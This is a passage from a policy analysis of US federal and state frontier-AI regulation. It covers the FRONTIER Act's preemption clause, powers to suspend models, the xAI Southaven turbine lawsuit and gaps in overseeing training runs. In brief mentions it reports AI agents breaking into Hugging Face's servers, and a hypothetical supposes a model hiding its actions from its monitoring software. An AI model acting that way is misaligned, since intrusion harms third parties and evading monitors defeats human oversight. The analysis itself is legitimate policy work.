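Some of the federal duties are stronger than the state ones. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold but would probably have met the federal one. The heavier duties would also reach companies with revenue as low as $50 million over three years if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI.

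But the clause preempts more state law than the bill replaces. It protects any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that matched last year's frontier with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the bill, and no state could make it publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks. Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

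The bill also sets no separate start date for the clause, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, California would lose its framework rule that day, but the federal one would not begin until March 1, 2028. The federal system for receiving incident reports could take 180 days to set up. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stand until their federal replacements are ready. The bill would need one more sentence to do this.

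The word "new" might already help the states, because California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors' summary is evidence against that reading, but judges interpret the statute itself. A date in the text would settle the question.

Lawsuits could open another gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, warns that the bill would displace state laws even though the federal version might not survive court review. Congress could provide that if a court strikes down a federal duty, state laws on the same subject take effect again.

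The clause would also limit states' efforts to find out who is training what. It covers information about a model's training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, so a state could not demand the FLOP count and location of a run on safety grounds. Under the bill's own federal registration, developers would provide only their names, offices, owners and contacts. A state might still ask for a run's FLOP count and location to plan its electricity grid. Courts would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine, as they did with Vermont's attempt to close a nuclear plant.

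A cloud company that only rents out servers is not a developer under the bill, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon also build models. If Texas required every cloud company to report its customers' training runs, the law might bind a small server-rental company but not Microsoft.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue under the federal act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause while the federal one continued. Federal officials could therefore take over a state's case and settle it for less, but the state could resume its case if the federal one were dismissed without a binding decision.

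The bill separately limits state courts. It would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except claims that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to bring those claims in federal court and prove them by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the omission. California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive, since the clause covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. The bill would give an engineer in Texas no comparable protection.

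### Powers to block a model

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal power designed to stop a dangerous training run or release, which current law lacks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing that finding and without warning the developer.

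Suppose the Secretary served such an order on March 1 and the developer requested a hearing on March 5. The Secretary would have until April 4 to rule. The provisional order would lapse a week after the ruling unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. No court could review the case until the final order, except on constitutional claims. A developer with a strong defense might lose about six weeks before a judge heard the case.

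The order would still apply if the developer moved to other data centers. It would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew of the order and helped to break it, which probably includes a cloud company that kept supplying chips. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so the developer could not use distillation to avoid the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

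This power would be the only one that federal officials, including the president, could use against a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not improvise with other laws. Bullock describes the June export control order against Anthropic's models as a scramble that relied on authorities written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. An official could still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

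The Secretary would still have to learn of the danger in time, and the bill requires no notice before a large training run. The Secretary would rely mainly on incident reports and on the verifiers that the largest developers must hire, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger. Verifiers could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to adopt them.

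Senate negotiators are working on a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

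Under Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

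Requiring the government to go to court first would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, which is a reasonable worry after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The process need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But the government would need to have its case ready, and without advance notice of training runs it might not have any evidence.

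The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, so a state law requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" would fall outside its plain terms. The rule making Commerce's power exclusive applies only to federal officials. A developer would still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the procedure Congress designed, and it would have a good chance of winning if the order halted a run in another state.

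### Five state rules under three clauses

The table applies the three clauses whose wording is known to the same five rules. It omits the December 2025 order, which does not by itself displace state law, and the Senate and Anthropic proposals, whose clauses are unpublished or due for rewriting.

| State or local rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
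| California's published safety frameworks | Displaced for 10 years | Displaced for 3 years | Displaced, no end date |
| New York's registration | Displaced for 10 years | Probably displaced for 3 years | Probably displaced, no end date |
| Illinois's audits | Displaced for 10 years | Displaced for 3 years | Displaced, no end date |
| County data center moratorium | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
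| State large-load tariff | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

New York has the best argument against preemption of the three states. The June draft spared rules on what happens after a model's release, and New York's filing requirement applies to operating a model as well as developing one. The FRONTIER Act mentions registration only where the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk, and New York could argue that a list of owners and contacts is unrelated to that goal.

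A three-year freeze starting in early 2027 would have postponed Illinois's first audits from 2028 to 2030. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with federal audits a year after enactment, so Illinois would lose little if Commerce carried out its duties.

The two local rules survive because they regulate buildings and electricity, regardless of what the computers do. A county that banned only data centers used for training AI would face a greater risk of preemption under the June draft, because a court might decide that the ban specifically regulated AI development.

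If Congress turned the FRONTIER Act's clause into a floor, all five rules would survive. Developers would still face some duplicate filings, which a state could reduce by accepting the federal report, as California and New York already allow for incident reports.

### The arguments for and against

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to prevent what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Their case rests on the two conditions Fu and Phillips-Robins gave for national rules, a single national market and scarce expertise. In a single national market, the strictest state can set the rule for people who never voted there.

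Bullock's examples support the point about expertise. Illinois does not explicitly authorize its officials to write detailed audit rules, and developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by demanding less. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with cursory descriptions of its practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency with rulemaking power could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

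Federal expertise justifies a federal standard, but it doesn't justify a ban on stricter state standards. Only the argument for uniformity supports such a ban, and so far the states have kept their rules similar by copying one another. If one state adopted an extreme rule, Congress could override that rule alone.

Bullock wants Congress to preempt state law one issue at a time. Broad clauses override laws that nobody has examined, and they antagonize groups such as child safety advocates, who would gain nothing from a frontier safety bill. A broad ceiling could also lock in rules written for the models of 2026, because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones.

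The best reply is that if Congress seldom passes AI laws, it may take one step and never get to the next, leaving developers with conflicting state rules on every other subject. That is a real problem, but it is easier to correct than an excessive federal ceiling. Any state can amend its own law, as Texas did within four months of the 2021 storm, while a state bound by a federal ceiling must wait for Congress.

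Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, favors preempting state law early and tying preemption to federal duties. Companies would accept real obligations in exchange for a single set of rules before many states have written their own. The record in Congress suggests that only this kind of trade is likely to pass. A moratorium with no duties attached got one vote in the Senate, while versions with duties attracted sponsors from both parties.

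The danger is that preemption takes effect automatically, while duties need an agency to carry them out. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Congress could make preemption conditional, so that the state laws would return if Commerce missed its deadline for framework rules or licensed no verifiers. The Clean Air Act has a similar backstop, but there the federal government steps in for the states.

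Carson defends the states as a backstop, saying that for two decades they have held technology companies accountable while Congress stalled. Congress's record on grid reliability supports this concern, since it made the standards mandatory only after the 2003 blackout. The strongest reply is that the state frontier laws are a weak backstop, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Letting state attorneys general enforce stronger federal rules would keep a second enforcer without adding another set of rules. That would help if a federal agency neglected its duties, but if its rules no longer fit the danger, states would need room to add their own requirements.

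On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and sponsors would have to introduce them again.

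## Finding and closing gaps between jurisdictions

The Attleboro gap opened because no government had the legal power to regulate a sale. A gap can also open where several governments have power over the same project, as Memphis residents found when the developer xAI built Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee powered by gas turbines in Mississippi. SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026 and has renamed it SpaceXAI.

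### Turbines on both sides of a state line

The local chamber of commerce announced xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines there. In August, the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had no permits on file for the turbines, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which published that account, has represented the project's opponents throughout.

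In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35, and thermal images later that month showed more than 30 of them running. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. On July 2 the county approved the 15. It also accepted that any company could run turbines without a permit as long as they were "temporary". SELC appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning it saw nothing left to decide.

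On July 16, 2025, the day SELC appealed, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) uses the company's emails with Mississippi's environmental department to reconstruct what happened next. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the department that the company planned to install turbines. The department replied four days later, and the first three turbines were on the site by August 1. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January.

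Together the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, enough to power roughly 350,000 H100-class chips. That many chips could pass 10^26 FLOP in under ten days. Neighbors first learned of the turbines from their noise in November.

Mississippi held a public hearing in February 2026 and on March 10 approved xAI's permit for 41 turbines producing 1.2 gigawatts. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that about 20 were already running. The permit was for a permanent plant, which xAI expected to finish early in 2027. Meanwhile the company kept adding temporary units, and had 57 by June, according to court filings cited in Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

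### Who decides whether xAI needed a permit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026. The county officially meets federal air standards, and in such counties a company needs a permit before it builds a plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. By October, after xAI had added more turbines, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the figure above 5,000 tons. Earthjustice and SELC represent the NAACP.

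The NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines until they had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation. One violation a day from August 1, 2025, until the NAACP sued would cost up to about $32 million. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, puts xAI's investment in the state at $20 billion.

xAI's main defense is that its turbines sit on trailers, so they are mobile sources, which Mississippi's rules exempt. The state had agreed in its July 2025 letter. It also called the turbines temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, and xAI argues that it relied on this. The company further argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

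Reeves told the court that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy". He expects the data centers to create thousands of jobs, and he argued that the investment would keep other customers' electricity rates from rising. The argument about rates has some merit, since a data center with its own turbines takes less power from the public grid.

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to intervene in the citizen suit against xAI and have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that citizens may not pursue a case that the federal government has chosen to drop. The department attached a Pentagon official's statement that xAI's Grok model had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the motion in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of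 Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026). The government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private company to demand its dismissal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the EPA join the case but rejected the government's argument, finding that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to end a citizen's suit. The government had already appealed in September, treating her delay as a refusal, but the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

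On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. The state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The letter might still help xAI if the court ever sets a penalty. On the constitutional question, Brown reasoned that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the government's power (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). She has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

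The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* separates two decisions that the government had treated as one. An agency may admit that a company broke a rule and choose not to punish it, or it may decide that the rule never applied. Mississippi did the latter. But in January 2026 the EPA had written in new emission standards for turbines that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary.

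### Where gaps come from

Shelby County regulates smokestacks in Memphis but not across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, although smoke from Southaven drifts into Memphis. The Clean Air Act lets a state or county ask the EPA to act against a polluter in a neighboring state, but this is little use to Memphis while the EPA supports the Southaven polluter in court.

A definition can create a gap. xAI's turbines are about 100 feet long, weigh more than 200,000 pounds each, and sit on concrete pads, yet they went without permits as long as officials accepted that they were "mobile". The AI laws have the same weakness. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, a California official concluded that this was not a reportable incident.

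Some rules apply only above a size or revenue threshold. The power rules start at 50 megawatts in New York's moratorium and 75 megawatts in Texas, and the heavier state AI duties start at $500 million in revenue. A developer can spread one training run over several sites, so a rule that applies to each building separately may not cover the run, even if a rule that applies to the developer would cover it.

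An air regulator and an AI regulator could each hold a complete file on one of two affiliated companies and never connect them. MZX Tech, which owns the power plant, is a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. Its parent, xAI, which develops the models, is a Nevada corporation with its main office in California. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists the same Palo Alto address for both.

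American inspectors cannot enter a foreign data center without the host country's permission. The November export rule covers foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and it is not meant to cover a San Francisco lab that rents computers overseas.

A gap can also open when governments decline to enforce the law. Mississippi and the EPA both had the authority and staff to require permits in Southaven but chose not to, and for the neighbors the effect was much the same as having no law. The federal government was also a customer of the company it was defending.

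### Do developers move to escape regulation?

The dates leave it unclear whether xAI bought the former power plant site in Southaven to escape regulation. Shelby County had approved 15 of xAI's turbines two weeks before the purchase and had accepted unpermitted "temporary" ones. xAI may have wanted to escape the opposition in Memphis more than the rules there. The site was also convenient for generating power, and the data center itself stayed in Tennessee.

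Better evidence comes from factories. The economist Michael Greenstone found in 2002 that counties that faced stricter rules for failing federal air standards lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. That figure does not separate jobs that moved elsewhere from jobs that disappeared.

Companies can move computing equipment faster than a steel mill. China shut down bitcoin mining in mid-2021, and Cambridge researchers estimated that the American share of the world's mining rose from 17 percent that April to 35 percent in August. Within months, about a fifth of the world's mining was again happening in China, covertly. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until early 2022, and developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than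 a gigawatt built, under construction or planned. The pause was only part of the reason, since land and power are also cheaper in Johor.

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California, but in 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing the company's plan to restructure, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving the state. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and its agreement with the attorney general included a promise to stay. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas, citing a California law about schools and gender identity, but in April 2026 the NAACP still listed California as the main place of business of his AI company, xAI.

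Rules about buildings and power push data centers elsewhere, especially across a nearby border, and outright bans move computing abroad. There is little sign that reporting duties make frontier developers leave a state, since writing a safety plan costs far less than losing the state's customers. A state that attached AI reporting to its building permits would risk losing data centers. Developers would find the same duty harder to escape if it applied to them directly.

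### One run in three places

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $3 billion in revenue plans to train a model and sell it in the United States and Europe. The training run will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP and start on March 1, 2027, with today's laws still in force. The developer rents 40,000 Rubin chips at a 100-megawatt site in Texas and 20,000 at a 50-megawatt site in Malaysia. Its subsidiary owns a third site, in Tennessee, with 20,000 chips and its own gas turbines.

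In 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization, the 80,000 chips do about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second and finish the run in about a week. Coordinating distant sites would slow a real run. Texas does half the work, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other two sites do 0.75 × 10^26 each, so only Texas passes 10^26 by itself.

| Government | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Has the developer's safety plan | Hears of a critical incident within 15 days | Can sue if the developer broke its plan |
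| New York and Illinois | Have its owners' names and contacts | Hear of a critical incident within 72 hours | Can sue over missing reports |
| Texas | Knows the site's power demand and backup generators | Can cut its power in a grid emergency | Learns nothing about the model |
| Tennessee | Has the turbines' air permit file | Can act against illegal emissions | Learns nothing about the model |
| Malaysia | Has its own site and power approvals | Can act against the site under its own laws | Can act against the site only |
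| US federal government | Has export records for the chips in Malaysia | Has emergency powers meant for other purposes | Can test the model if the developer agrees |
| European Commission | Knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Can ask questions, with disputed authority before release | Can examine the model, fine the developer or close the European market |

Only the European Commission is entitled to notice before the training run. Under the two-week deadline, if the plan is approved in January, the notice is due by early February. The notice need not mention Texas, Tennessee or Malaysia, and the developer does not have to send a copy to the US federal government.

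Suppose that on March 4 an engineer discovers that the model has been hiding its actions from the software that monitors it, and the developer decides the same day that this is a critical safety incident. Its report is due in New York and Illinois on March 7, a day before the run ends, and in California on March 19, eleven days after the run ends. A less cautious developer might decide that the deception did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough to qualify as a critical safety incident, and report nothing.

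Suppose an official then wants to stop the run. If the Tennessee turbines lack a valid permit, the state could seek to shut them down. That would take a quarter of the chips offline and delay the finish by a little over a day. Losing the Texas site would delay it by about four days, but Texas is allowed to cut the site's power only to protect the grid.

California's attorney general could ask a judge to stop the developer under the state's general public nuisance law, though nobody has tested that law on a training run. The order could cover all three sites, because a California court can give orders to a California company about what it does elsewhere. The developer would reply that California was halting business in two other states and abroad, and it might win on that point.

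By June the model is on sale, and officials in Texas and Tennessee still have no document that connects their buildings to it.

### Making the duty follow the developer

Requiring developers to file one notice before training would fill most of the gaps in that table. The notice would list the planned FLOP total, every site the developer expected to use and the owner of each. It would also cover the Malaysian site, since the developer has to answer questions in California about its conduct abroad. California could require this notice now, and a court would be more likely to accept it than a stop order. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would block states from requiring it on safety grounds, so Congress would have to put the requirement in the federal bill.

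Oversight rules should count affiliates' compute together. California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot stay under the $500 million threshold by splitting into smaller companies. The act does not expressly do the same for compute. A notice should cover every company under common control and name the parent.

The NAACP's suit shows a second way to deal with affiliates, by holding whoever runs the operation liable along with the owner. The NAACP's lawyers collected evidence that an xAI vice president who dealt with the regulator was also an officer of MZX Tech. Their wording follows a 1998 Supreme Court ruling about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The Court held, under a different environmental law, that a parent company is directly liable if it manages the plant's pollution itself.

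Better definitions would describe what a thing does. A generator that powers a building from a concrete pad is stationary, however it got there. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers has caused an incident even if nobody was hurt. A compute threshold should apply to the developer's total across all its sites.

The United States can attach conditions to the chips it exports to data centers abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department offered trusted foreign data centers easier access to American chips if they accepted reporting and on-site reviews. The conditions could also include notice of large training runs. They would not cover a foreign developer using chips made elsewhere, which would require an agreement between governments.

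### Sharing what each state knows

States can cooperate without the federal government. The Constitution requires Congress to approve interstate compacts, but the Supreme Court held in 1978 that this requirement applies only to agreements that would increase state power at the expense of federal authority. The federal government can also take part. Since 1961 it has shared a commission with Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania that reviews large water projects in the Delaware River basin. A similar body for greater Memphis could have reviewed the data center and its power plant as one project.

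An interstate compact works only if the right states join. Mississippi gained investment from the gap at Southaven and had little reason to close it. The compacts on low-level nuclear waste failed because each state wanted another to host the dump. Sharing technical staff is easier because no state has to accept something it doesn't want. California, New York and Illinois could start with a joint team to read safety plans, which Texas could join later.

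Sharing incident reports would help even without a compact. Agreement States already pass reports of accidents with radioactive materials to a national database run for the NRC. A similar database for AI would let New York's 72-hour report reach California twelve days before California's own deadline. California and Illinois would first have to loosen their confidentiality rules.

### When the regulators agree not to act

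Letting states enforce federal rules guards against a federal agency that fails to act, but it would not have helped in Southaven, because Mississippi agreed with Washington. Only the NAACP's suit kept the permit question open. *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?* reports that citizens have brought more than 2,000 such suits over five decades.

The Justice Department's theory would end that protection whenever the government objected. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* warns that the theory could spread to other statutes. The government has a fair point that private groups do not answer to voters and may ignore the wider costs of a case. But Congress already lets officials take over by filing their own case within the 60-day notice period and seriously pursuing it. The government's theory would let them stop a suit without bringing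 their own.

Citizen suits are slow. Fifteen months after the first Southaven turbines arrived, the court had not decided whether they were legal, and the permanent plant may replace them before it rules. Citizen suits also depend on harm that people can see and prove. One NAACP member lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night, and the NAACP's allies photographed the plant from the air. Someone in Ohio who is afraid of a model being trained has no such injury, so a federal court would probably refuse to hear the case.

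A state could avoid both obstacles by letting people sue under state law in its own courts. Such suits involve no federal power, and state courts need not follow the federal rules on who may sue. California has done this for workplaces since 2004, letting employees sue for penalties that state officials have not pursued, with most of the money going to the state. Employers complained of abusive suits, and the legislature tightened the law in 2024. The three state AI laws leave penalties to the attorney general. A narrow private right to sue, limited to cases where a developer failed to publish a required document, would need no expert judgment about the model, since anyone could check the developer's website for the document.
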